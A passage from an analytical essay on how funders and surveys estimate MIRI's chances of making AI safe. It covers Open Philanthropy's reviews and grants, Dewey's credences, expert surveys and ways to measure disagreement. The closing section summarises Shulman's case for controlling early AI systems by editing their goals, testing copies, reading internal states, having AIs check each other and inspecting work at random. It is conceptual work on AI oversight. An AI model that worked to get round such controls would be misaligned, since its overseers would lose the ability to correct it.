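He also objected to the choice of papers. *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations between statements, and *Asymptotic Convergence* learns from patterns in past answers. He wrote that neither was very interesting alone, but that MIRI was interested because the obvious ways of doing the two things did not fit together, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. He had counted the two papers as one result. Open Philanthropy also left out a paper on game theory, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which he thought had at least a 40% chance of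 being rated "good".

Open Philanthropy had asked for work by MIRI's newer staff because it wanted to see what an additional researcher might contribute and to avoid older work that Christiano, one of its own advisers, might have worked on. Soares later called the affair an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability, but Open Philanthropy's staff thought he was discounting only the outside reviews.

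A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was not persuaded. He wrote that MIRI should have sent whatever academics would rate most highly, because people already worried about the technical quality of its work. He also thought that if MIRI could not convince Dewey, it was unlikely to be able to work with the wider AI community. This second point concerns adoption as well as quality, since the builders of a powerful AI can't use research whose value they don't understand.

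A lukewarm review should lower a donor's estimate of a paper more if reviewers usually praise good work. Suppose a donor thinks a paper has a 50% chance of being valuable and a 50% chance of being worthless, and that reviewers praise 20% of valuable papers and 5% of worthless ones. A lukewarm review then lowers the chance that the paper is valuable only to 46%, while an enthusiastic one raises it to 80%. If reviewers instead praise 70% of valuable papers, a lukewarm review lowers the chance to 24%. MIRI's forecasts fit the first case, and its critic was assuming something like the second.

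Yudkowsky gave a reason for the first in comments that he wrote before the reviews and that Soares published with his own. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved. He also thought a solution fit for a real AI would probably have a simple core, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He took hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He may be right, since good ideas often look obvious afterwards. But an outsider who accepts this can no longer count an easy result against MIRI, and needs some other way to tell a simple insight from a trivial one.

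### A grant despite the reviews

Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant and recommended $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant so far and its second-largest single contribution. The amount is a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy thought of MIRI's chances, because the funder thought one could argue for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year and chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude.

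Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for a grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving an AI human values, and might again do good in ways that were hard to predict. A grant would bring more people and more varied ideas into the field, and would partly compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Wei Dai's 2013 worries about leaks and competitors did not include this kind of harm.

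### Dewey's credences

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the category that covered all five of the reviewed results. He attached a credence to each of his main claims, though he marked some with a question mark and expected parts of the assessment to be wrong.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The research will be applicable to advanced AI | About 25% |
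| If it matures and people do little other safety research, it will significantly help to make AI safe | About 20% |
| Other research, especially on AI that learns to reason from people, looks more promising | About 75% |
| If it matures and other safety research goes ahead, it will significantly help | About 10% |

As Dewey understood MIRI's case, nobody had a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. Without one, designers would make many mistakes, and even a minor mistake could be catastrophic once the AI was too powerful for people to intervene. Dewey agreed that existing accounts were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be catastrophic. Soares thought Dewey's summary was decent, but added that a seriously flawed design would most probably not work, or would misbehave so obviously that nobody would use it.

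Dewey doubted that the research would apply to real systems because he couldn't find a case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to design or fix an AI. The best-known description, AIXI, defines an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker argument than MIRI's.

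Dewey also expected promising research to have more supporters among AI researchers. MIRI's position outside universities might explain some of the lack of interest. For example, he believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance that few philosophers had taken up. But he believed this mainly because a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously told him so, and he had no similar testimony about the rest of the research.

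Dewey preferred an alternative, drawn mainly from Christiano's writing, of training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The AI would not have to copy human judgement perfectly, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to tell that a user would not approve of being killed. Dewey thought that if this worked, MIRI's research would have little to add, so he halved his credence from 20% to 10%. Of the four factors in MIRI's chance of making the difference, this judgement concerns need, while his doubts about applicability are closer to adoption.

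The 10% estimate assumes that the research has already reached a high level of maturity. Someone who thought it had a 10% chance of reaching that level in time would put the overall chance of significant help at 1%, without considering whether that help would prevent a catastrophe.

Dewey's credence also depends partly on MIRI's own optimism. He thought highly of its researchers, and wrote that their confidence significantly raised the lowest credence he was willing to give. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. Averaging his 10% with estimates from MIRI's staff therefore counts part of their opinion twice. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size for this work, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

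Dai replied that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. He guessed that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it who could answer objections. Dai's own objection was that an AI whose human overseers forbid dangerous techniques has to keep up with rivals whose builders allow them. Explaining how it could do so makes the approach more complicated and harder to defend.

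Someone objected that Christiano had also written far less than MIRI in defence of his approach. Dai answered that people therefore had little information about how promising the approach was, and that it was too early to call it better than MIRI's. This is a good reason to be less certain than 75%, though it does not make MIRI's research any more applicable. Learning from human feedback has since become a standard part of training language models, so Dewey was right that the approach would suit the AI that companies built. It is still unclear whether it will keep much more capable systems safe.

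### One favourable review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, to cover about half of MIRI's budget. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the earlier rate. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation, both in the field and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

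Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical about the research. But it now had much firmer grounds for saying the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which was enough for a funder willing to back unlikely projects. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI-safety grants in the meantime, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

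One enthusiastic reviewer is stronger evidence if the funder asked only a few people. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of loving worthless work, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 12 reviewers, the number in 2016, will love it. That overstates the problem here, because the 2016 reviewers mostly read other papers. A donor would still want to know how many people Open Philanthropy had asked about logical induction before it found this enthusiastic reviewer.

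### Who is qualified to judge

Open Philanthropy found few people clearly qualified to assess MIRI's work, which fell between academic subjects. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than Open Philanthropy's other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problems better.

Another possible explanation is that people who find a subject promising are more likely to keep studying it. Suppose 100 able researchers look into an agenda and 10 of them like it. Eight of those 10 keep working on it for years, as do two of the other 90. A funder that consults only those 10 long-term researchers will hear from eight supporters and two sceptics, although 90 of the original 100 were unimpressed.

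Long study did not always produce agreement with MIRI, however. Christiano started with its approach and then moved towards machine learning. Dewey had been one of its research associates, and he was still unconvinced after his 100 hours of study. Their doubts carry extra weight because both men had made the effort to understand MIRI's work.

Choosing reviewers from outside MIRI's circle can introduce the opposite bias. Dai noticed that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI, a company that builds AI by machine learning. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, Dai found no sign that it had engaged similar advisers who were inclined to be critical. When someone remarked that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, Dai listed other contributors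 to an online forum on agent foundations, but three of them had since joined MIRI and one had written *Optimal Predictors*. People have also proposed a jury of AI researchers, which would face the same difficulty.

Even a neutral expert can judge a proof more easily than its effect on the safety of a future AI. Open Philanthropy partly allowed for this by asking the outside reviewers about the results' novelty, difficulty and contribution to the theory of reasoning, and leaving the connection with AI risk to its advisers. The professors' low opinion of *Asymptotic Convergence* is therefore good evidence about the paper but much weaker evidence about MIRI's chances of making future AI safer.

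Soares thought the advisers and MIRI agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first very capable AI systems reason. He guessed that they differed over how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and over whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first, neither of which a review of five results could settle.

### Reviews by committee

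Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a third grant, of $2,652,500 over two years, in February 2019. This time the Committee for Effective Altruism Support investigated the grant, and its members checked the public explanation but did not write it. Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against the grant much as it had before.

A committee's grant can hide wide disagreement among its members. If one of four members thinks MIRI deserves $1 million and the others would give it nothing, their average is $250,000, the same as if all four favoured $250,000. A donor has little to ask a committee that agrees, but should find out what a lone enthusiast knows.

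By 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for technical safety research in areas it had chosen in advance, and applicants began with a statement of at most 300 words. This process is much quicker than the 2016 review. It also means the funder has largely decided which kinds of research could make AI safer before anyone reads an application, so a reviewer who disagrees with the choice of areas has less influence.

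The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to Tallinn and other donors, keeps its reviewers' judgements separate for longer. Each reviewer states how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and the donors state how far they trust each reviewer. A computer program then combines these figures, favouring applicants whom at least one reviewer strongly supports. An enthusiast like the one in 2017 can therefore direct money to MIRI without first persuading the sceptics. But the fund mainly publishes the resulting grants, so other donors can't see how far its reviewers disagreed.

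## Collecting estimates and measuring how far they differ

To learn how far informed people disagree about MIRI, a donor has to ask several of them the same question and compare the answers. No published survey appears to have asked a panel for the odds that a named AI-safety organisation will succeed. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about AI risk in general, an experiment in which six researchers valued a set of grants, and public forecasts about one company's research programme. This evidence suggests that much of an apparent disagreement can come from the choice of people, the wording of the question and the method of summarising the answers.

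### Asking the question

The choice of panel can decide the result. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* wanted a diverse group of people in the field and approached several MIRI staff, but none was available, so the interviews lack one end of the range of opinion. A panel on MIRI's chances should include its staff, its critics, and outsiders who have studied its work, and the results should be reported for each group as well as for the whole panel.

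The question has to specify one success event and what would have happened without the organisation. For example, researchers could ask for the probability that humanity survives the arrival of AI far more capable than people, and would not have survived it if MIRI had closed in 2013. Respondents will still interpret the question differently, as the interviewer found, so they should also explain their answers.

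Experts should answer in private, before they discuss the question. Salamon had become hesitant even to bring up MIRI's odds with Yudkowsky, and a panel that starts with a discussion would miss opinions like hers. Asking each expert for two numbers also helps, one based on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account. Dewey's credence, for example, already included some of the MIRI staff's confidence.

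Panel members should answer the same question again a few weeks later, without seeing their first answers, to show how stable each person's estimate is. A longer gap makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a new answer could reflect news about AI in the meantime. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large panel on the future of AI, first repeated one of its early questions after most of a year, according to its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

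### Measures of spread

Suppose five people give MIRI a 50%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1% chance of success.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Range | 0.1% to 50% |
| Interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) | 1% to 10% |
| Mean | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% |
| Average of the log-odds, turned back into a probability | 3.5% |
| Standard deviation of the log-odds | 2.6, a factor of about 13 in odds |

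To get the last two figures, we convert each probability to its log-odds, using natural logarithms. The five answers become 0, −2.2, −2.9, −4.6 and −6.9. Their average is −3.3, which corresponds to 3.5%. For the standard deviation, we add up the squared distances from that average, divide by four (one less than the number of people) and take the square root, which gives 2.6. Since e^2.6 is about 13, a typical member's odds are roughly 13 times higher or lower than the panel's average. The standard deviation of the percentages themselves would be 21 points, which barely reflects the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

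The range depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, and usually gets wider as a panel grows. The interquartile range is steadier, but here it leaves out the person who said 50%, who may know something the others don't. The median also doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, and it can be unstable if the panel has two camps. If three people say 1% and two say 50%, the median is 1%, but it rises to 50% if one of the three switches to 50%.

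The mean depends heavily on the most optimistic person, who contributes 10 of the 13.2 points. Averaging log-odds is instead sensitive to very low answers. If the most pessimistic person says one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the mean stays at 13.2% but the pooled estimate falls from 3.5% to 0.9%. The same change doubles the standard deviation of the log-odds, although few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world from a one-in-1,000 chance. A single answer of zero would reduce the pooled estimate to zero.

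The average a donor should use depends on why the panel disagrees. If the donor thinks exactly one of the five panelists understands the situation, but has no idea which, the right probability is the mean of the five estimates. If all five are making rough guesses from the same evidence, their errors are more likely to cancel out if the donor averages the log-odds. The choice changes this panel's estimate by almost a factor of four.

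Some of the spread may also come from people who would give a different answer on another day. If each person's odds changed by a factor of ten, up or down, when they answered again, their log-odds would change by 2.3. Squaring this and halving it, because both answers contain an error, gives an error variance of about 2.7. The variance of the panel's answers is 2.6 squared, or about 6.7, so roughly 40% of it would be due to instability. Without it, the standard deviation would fall from 2.6 to 2.0, or from a factor of 13 in odds to about 7.5.

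Experts can also be uncertain about estimates that are stable. When they forecast a date or a quantity, they can give a range, and two people with wide ranges may disagree less than their best guesses suggest. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation in the institute's forecasts. A chart showing only each expert's best guess would leave out the experts' own uncertainty.

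### Forecasts about one research programme

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning AI far more capable than people. Because the team had a stated goal and a deadline, forecasters could ask directly about its chances, and they did so in at least three ways.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 218 people gave a combined 1% chance to *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* by June 2027. OpenAI could make that announcement without having solved the problem. On Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, 108 people traded on *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* One trader asked whose list of core challenges counted, since Yudkowsky might consider a problem technical that OpenAI considered political. The market's creator said that Yudkowsky's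 list counted. The trader replied that the market could perhaps resolve to "no" immediately, because OpenAI was working on the challenges as OpenAI saw them.

Another 163 people traded on whether OpenAI's Superalignment project would produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027. To count, the breakthrough had to be about as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was for deep learning. Someone could reasonably think such a breakthrough much more likely than complete success.

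OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and both markets resolved to "no", as their rules required. Nobody learned whether the research would have worked. But a donor should still count this kind of failure when estimating an organisation's odds, because organisations close, lose staff and change their aims, as MIRI did.

These forecasts come from large crowds of volunteers, most of whom were probably not informed observers. A market price also doesn't show how far the traders disagreed, just as a grant doesn't show how far the committee members did.

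### Six researchers and nine grants

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) comes closer to the question about MIRI. Sempere asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine grants, counting only the good that would not have happened without them. One grant paid $150,000 for a MIRI programme to retrain people for AI-safety work. The researchers were friends and colleagues of Sempere who knew the field and whose judgement he trusted.

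Five of the researchers first made their estimates in two ways. They compared pairs of grants, and they separately compared each grant with a reference grant and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. This gave each person two 90% intervals for each grant. In 19 of the 45 cases, the same person's two intervals did not overlap. This was true of two of the five people for the MIRI grant.

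About a month later, most of the group discussed the grants for an hour and then gave new estimates. Sempere judged that these mostly agreed because their intervals overlapped. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, one person's interval ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's from 48 to 90, on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100. An interval as wide as the first overlaps with almost any other, so overlap is a weak test of agreement.

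The discussion may have spread knowledge or pressured people to conform. Sempere considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy and suggested having a second group value the grants independently. If the two groups reached similar results, pressure within either one would be a less likely explanation.

He had found larger differences a few months earlier. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), six researchers compared 15 pieces of writing, from a forum comment to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. They largely agreed on the ranking, but not on how much more valuable one work was than another. Fin Moorhouse estimated that the most valuable work was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at more than a trillion.

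Individual answers were inconsistent here too. Misha Yagudin's comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. The researchers spent only an hour or two on the exercise and might have done better with more time.

In 2013 Yudkowsky told Shulman that donors need only the relative plausibility of their options. Sempere's results slightly support this view, since people seem to rank projects more reliably than they estimate their value. But a ranking is enough only for a donor who gives everything to one project and whose options cost about the same. To compare a $150,000 grant with one for $1 million, the donor needs to know how many times as much good the larger grant would do.

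### Bensinger's survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He reached about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Open Philanthropy, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. Of these, 44 answered, or about 38%. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been

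- because humanity did not do enough technical research on AI safety;
- because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

| Group | First question: mean | Median | Second question: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI staff (5) | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| People who named another employer (22) | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| Everyone (44) | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

On the first question, the median odds at MIRI were 36 times the median odds elsewhere. But only five of the 17 people he asked at MIRI both answered and named their employer. People who expected disaster may also have been more willing to reply to a colleague known to expect it.

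The answers are relevant to MIRI's chances mainly because they indicate how much its research is needed. Someone who expects things to go well without more technical research has little reason to think MIRI will be indispensable. But the answers don't show how likely MIRI was to meet that need, and someone who expects disaster might give it almost no chance of doing so.

Many people explained how they had read the questions, and their answers could depend heavily on the reading. One person answered 50% to the second question but would have answered 15% on what they thought was the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but would have answered 38% on a literal reading, because the people deploying AI might themselves have bad intentions. It was also unclear how much value "drastically less" meant. In a later discussion, Bensinger said he would count a loss of 10% of humanity's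 potential as an existential catastrophe, while others thought most of the potential had to be lost.

Two people who follow the field closely predicted the survey's results badly. In 2017 Bensinger had guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would answer a question close to his first one with a probability above 10%. Only 11 of 19 (58%) did. Before he published the results, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for the same question, less than half the actual figures. This person correctly expected MIRI's staff to be far more pessimistic than the others, but guessed a mean of 40% for MIRI and 7% for everyone else, both much too low. Errors like these are a good reason to survey researchers instead of relying on impressions of how they disagree.

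At about the same time, another group of researchers asked 75 people for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean answer was 23% and the median 10%. These were lower than the answers to Bensinger's second question, although this survey's definition was broader, since it included deliberate misuse, and should have produced higher ones.

The two surveys' results differ partly because different people answered. Among those who named an employer, 19% of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the other survey. If Bensinger's share had also been 2%, the mean answer to his second question among these people would have fallen from about 38% to 29%, which accounts for roughly half of the 17-point gap between the surveys. The answer format may account for some of the rest. Bensinger let people write any number, while the other survey offered a list with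 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

More recent estimates from people who work on these risks are just as spread out. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the interquartile range 14% to 50%, and the full range 5% to 95%. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen people with similar views and given them widely read memos by prominent members of the field. An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards people worried about these risks, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic claimed. If the critic is right, the spread among everyone who has thought seriously about AI risk is even wider.

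### Which kind of research to fund

People can agree about the danger from AI and still disagree about which research would reduce it. At the same summit, each person could name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI-safety research, which came tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked much higher. These answers are judgements about where more resources would help most, so they shouldn't count as low estimates of the research's chances. Someone who thinks technical research is essential could still consider it well funded.

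*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports the views of 50 people with experience in AI alignment or in making grants in the field. They estimated the value of goods such as a new journalist or a new think tank, in units of one extra technical researcher. Neither separating respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience nor giving more weight to the more experienced made much difference to the results. So these differences in background do not explain much of their disagreement.

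The survey's median respondent valued a five-percentage-point improvement in American AI policy about as much as $8.1 million for a good grant-maker. Two commenters disagreed about whether this was plausible, without noticing that they had understood "five-percentage-point improvement" differently. One found the result extremely implausible, given the power of the American government. The other answered that the government's competence on the subject was close to zero, and that 5% of a very small number is easy to achieve. The survey had defined the improvement in percentiles. When the second commenter learned this, he said he would probably still make the same choice, but that he had not thought much about it.

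### How wording changes the answers of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. This still seems to be the latest published survey of its size. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that the next one's results should be out soon. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which appeared that November, still used the earlier survey for its comparison with human experts.

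Grace and her colleagues asked about extinction in several ways. In one version, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, so a writer can sound alarming or reassuring by choosing between two accurate figures. Publishing the individual answers, as Bensinger did, lets readers choose their own summary. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code that anyone can use to reanalyse the data from the larger survey.

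Small changes in wording had large effects on the answers in the same survey. The researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they differ by 69 years. A belief that some jobs need more than a list of tasks seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

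The effect can be far greater with very small probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the institute asked people for the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

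One of the people who wrote the institute's panel report replied that this difficulty is specific to measuring low probabilities and not typical of how wording affects surveys. That is probably right, but the difficulty is likely to arise with MIRI, since Shulman thought no fair group of experts would put its chance of making the difference at even a few percent. On the log-odds scale, the change of format moved the median by 13.6, more than five times the standard deviation of the invented panel above. A careful survey would randomly assign half the panel to give percentages and half to give odds, and treat any gap between the halves as a measure of how unreliable the estimates are.

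When two surveys differ in several ways at once, nobody can tell which difference mattered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, describes how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, their question had an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", they chose from broad bands instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

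### A share of votes reported as a probability

The wording of a question can both create and hide disagreement, as it did with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress in the report and its public announcement.

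These are different quantities, as titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert's best answer depends on how likely rapid progress is, and also on how the panel would vote with and without it:

expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it happens + P(not rapid) × share choosing it if it doesn't.

Here are four invented experts.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it otherwise | Expected share |
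|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| D | 23% | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| E | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| F | 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

C and D agree completely about AI but seem to disagree because D trusts the panel less. E thinks rapid progress is ten times as likely as F does, but they seem to agree because F expects the panel to split evenly whatever happens.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored forecasts by their squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected share. If it had used the absolute error, D should have answered 20%, the share D considers most likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its descriptions of the three scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one forecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. So nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities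 from their answers.

The choice of scenarios may also have hidden disagreement. Bouchard complained that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, so someone who expected AI to stall could only choose "slow". The report's author answered that "best matching" covers such cases, and that some of the panel thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both points suggest that people with very different views of AI could have given the same answer.

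After these criticisms, the institute corrected the wording in the report and the announcement, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). It defended the question itself, arguing that the panel's votes can be counted in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. The institute can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what the other experts will say. He also pointed out that this was one question among many and that the report's main findings did not depend on it.

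His defence is a reason to ask people to predict a panel's votes, but not a reason to think their answers would reveal what they believe about AI. titotal suggested that the experts first state the probability of each scenario, which nobody can score, and then predict the panel's votes, which the institute can score.

People may never agree on whether MIRI made the difference between catastrophe and survival, so anyone surveying opinion about MIRI will be tempted to ask instead what share of a panel will say in 2040 that it did. A low answer would be hard to interpret, because it might come from someone who thinks MIRI will fail or from someone who thinks it will succeed and get no credit.

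## Testing whether different views of the long-run future explain the gap

Measuring how far two people's estimates differ doesn't show why they differ. One person may give MIRI low odds of success because its mathematics looks weak, and another because they think AI companies will probably make AI safe without it. An impressive new theorem from MIRI should raise the first person's estimate a lot and the second person's hardly at all.

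A disagreement about MIRI can come from three sources:

- The team and its research: how likely MIRI's staff are to solve the problems they work on.
- The long-run model: a person's view of how AI and the world will develop over decades, and of what present results will lead to.
- The value of the far future: how much it matters whether humanity survives for millions of years and perhaps settles other stars.

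The value of the far future affects how much success is worth, but not how likely it is. Suppose two donors both give MIRI a 0.1% chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival. One counts only the eight billion or so people alive today, while the other also counts 10^50 people who might live later. Their estimates of the value of a gift to MIRI would differ by a factor of more than 10^40, even though they agree on MIRI's odds. Values can still affect the odds indirectly, since people who care most about the far future are more likely to study MIRI's work or join it.

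### Dividing a gap by factor

When people write their estimates as a chain of factors, it is possible to work out how much each factor contributes to the gap. Observers A and B, who filled in the four factors earlier, put MIRI's chance of making the difference at 5.4% and 0.018%. A's estimate is 300 times B's, because 2 × 5 × 15 × 2 = 300. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

log 300 = log 2 + log 5 + log 15 + log 2.

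Dividing each term by log 300 gives that factor's share of the gap.

| Factor | A's figure ÷ B's | Natural logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 2 | 0.69 | 12% |
| Need | 5 | 1.61 | 28% |
| Solution | 15 | 2.71 | 47% |
| Adoption | 2 | 0.69 | 12% |
| All four | 300 | 5.70 | 100% |

The share of the gap explained by the figure for the solution, if measured in percentage points, depends on whose estimate is changed. If B adopts A's figure, B's estimate rises from 0.018% to 0.27%, which closes 5% of the gap. If A adopts B's figure, A's estimate falls from 5.4% to 0.36%, which closes 94% of it. On the logarithmic scale, the share is 47% either way.

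Different opinions of MIRI could account for anywhere between 0% and 47% of this gap. A and B differ by a factor of 15 about the solution, which makes up the 47%, but they could differ because of the team's ability or the problem's difficulty. If difficulty accounts for a factor of five and ability for a factor of three, the team accounts for only about 19% of the whole gap. Timing, need and adoption belong to the long-run model, so they don't add to the team's share.

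The method can fail badly when one belief affects several factors. Two more invented observers, G and H, both accept the figures from the earlier example. If the problem is easy, others have a 90% chance of succeeding without MIRI, and MIRI has a 50% chance of solving it. If the problem is hard, those chances fall to 10% and 2%. G and H disagree only about how likely the problem is to be easy, which G puts at 80% and H at 20%.

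| Factor | G | H | G's figure ÷ H's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others fail | 26% | 74% | 0.35 | −180% |
| MIRI succeeds, given that others fail | 16.8% | 3.3% | 5.1 | 280% |
| Both | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.8 | 100% |

G and H agree exactly about what MIRI's researchers can do with an easy problem or a hard one, though a reader who saw only the shares would think they had very different opinions of the researchers. The two factors also push the final estimates in opposite directions, so a large disagreement about the problem produces only a small gap between the estimates.

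A safer method is to work out how much of the gap each belief accounts for. One person adopts the other's view on a single question, keeps all their other views, and makes a new estimate. If G adopts H's view of how hard the problem is, the gap disappears. When two people disagree about several questions, the result can depend on which view they exchange first, so they should try more than one order.

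### What Shulman said would close the gap

Shulman did roughly this in 2013. He told Yudkowsky that if he adopted Yudkowsky's views on every factual question except MIRI's productivity, there would be "much less of a gap" between them. These questions included how hard it is to build a powerful AI and to make one friendly, how competent other researchers and governments are, whether there will be signs that powerful AI is close, and how people will react to those signs.

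This is the most direct evidence from 2013 that the long-run model mattered more than opinions of the team. But "much less" is vague, and Yudkowsky never gave a number. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky's estimate was 10% and Shulman's was 0.1%. If adopting Yudkowsky's other views raised Shulman's estimate to 0.5%, the gap would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. Most people would call that much less, but the change would close only 35% of the original gap on a logarithmic scale. The long-run model would account for more than half of the gap only if Shulman's estimate rose above 1%.

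Shulman suspected that Yudkowsky's opinions leaned towards a larger role for himself, which also makes the sources of disagreement harder to separate. Someone who shares this suspicion will distrust both Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI and his confidence in his research, so it can lower several factors at once.

### Help from early AI systems

Shulman's long-run model differed from Yudkowsky's largely in how much help he expected before AI became too powerful to control. He thought people could keep an AI from doing harm if it was not vastly smarter than they were, just as they restrain one another. Its designers would also have advantages that the police lack, because they could change its goals, test copies of it in detail and read its internal states.

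They could then put such AIs to work on safety. Shulman claimed that a few hundred fast AIs could finish the job in under a month, and the arithmetic supports this. Fifty people working for 50 years do 2,500 years of work, while 100 AIs running 1,200 times as fast would do 10,000 years of work in a month. Each AI would also have the equivalent of 100 years to think, so the argument still works if the steps have to be done in sequence, as Yudkowsky thought they probably did.

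He also expected more help from people, because a large part of the AI community would be more likely to turn to safety as powerful AI came visibly closer. Better forecasting, better global governance, or computer emulations of human brains that arrived before other powerful AI might make the job easier too. All these reasons lower the chance that anyone will need MIRI's solution, and none depends on the quality of its mathematics.

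Wei Dai doubted this because he thought the hard part was philosophy, which an AI could be bad at even if it was very good at technical problems. Shulman suggested that the AIs could predict what human philosophers would conclude. Dai replied that an AI that could do this through general intelligence alone would probably already be far better than people in many other fields, and therefore dangerous.

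Shulman had smaller tasks in mind for AIs, such as finding a proof that a computer could check or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. People could chain many such tasks together, have the AIs check one another, and inspect some of the work at random. He also thought AIs with mainly technical skills could help design others that were better at philosophy or easier to control.

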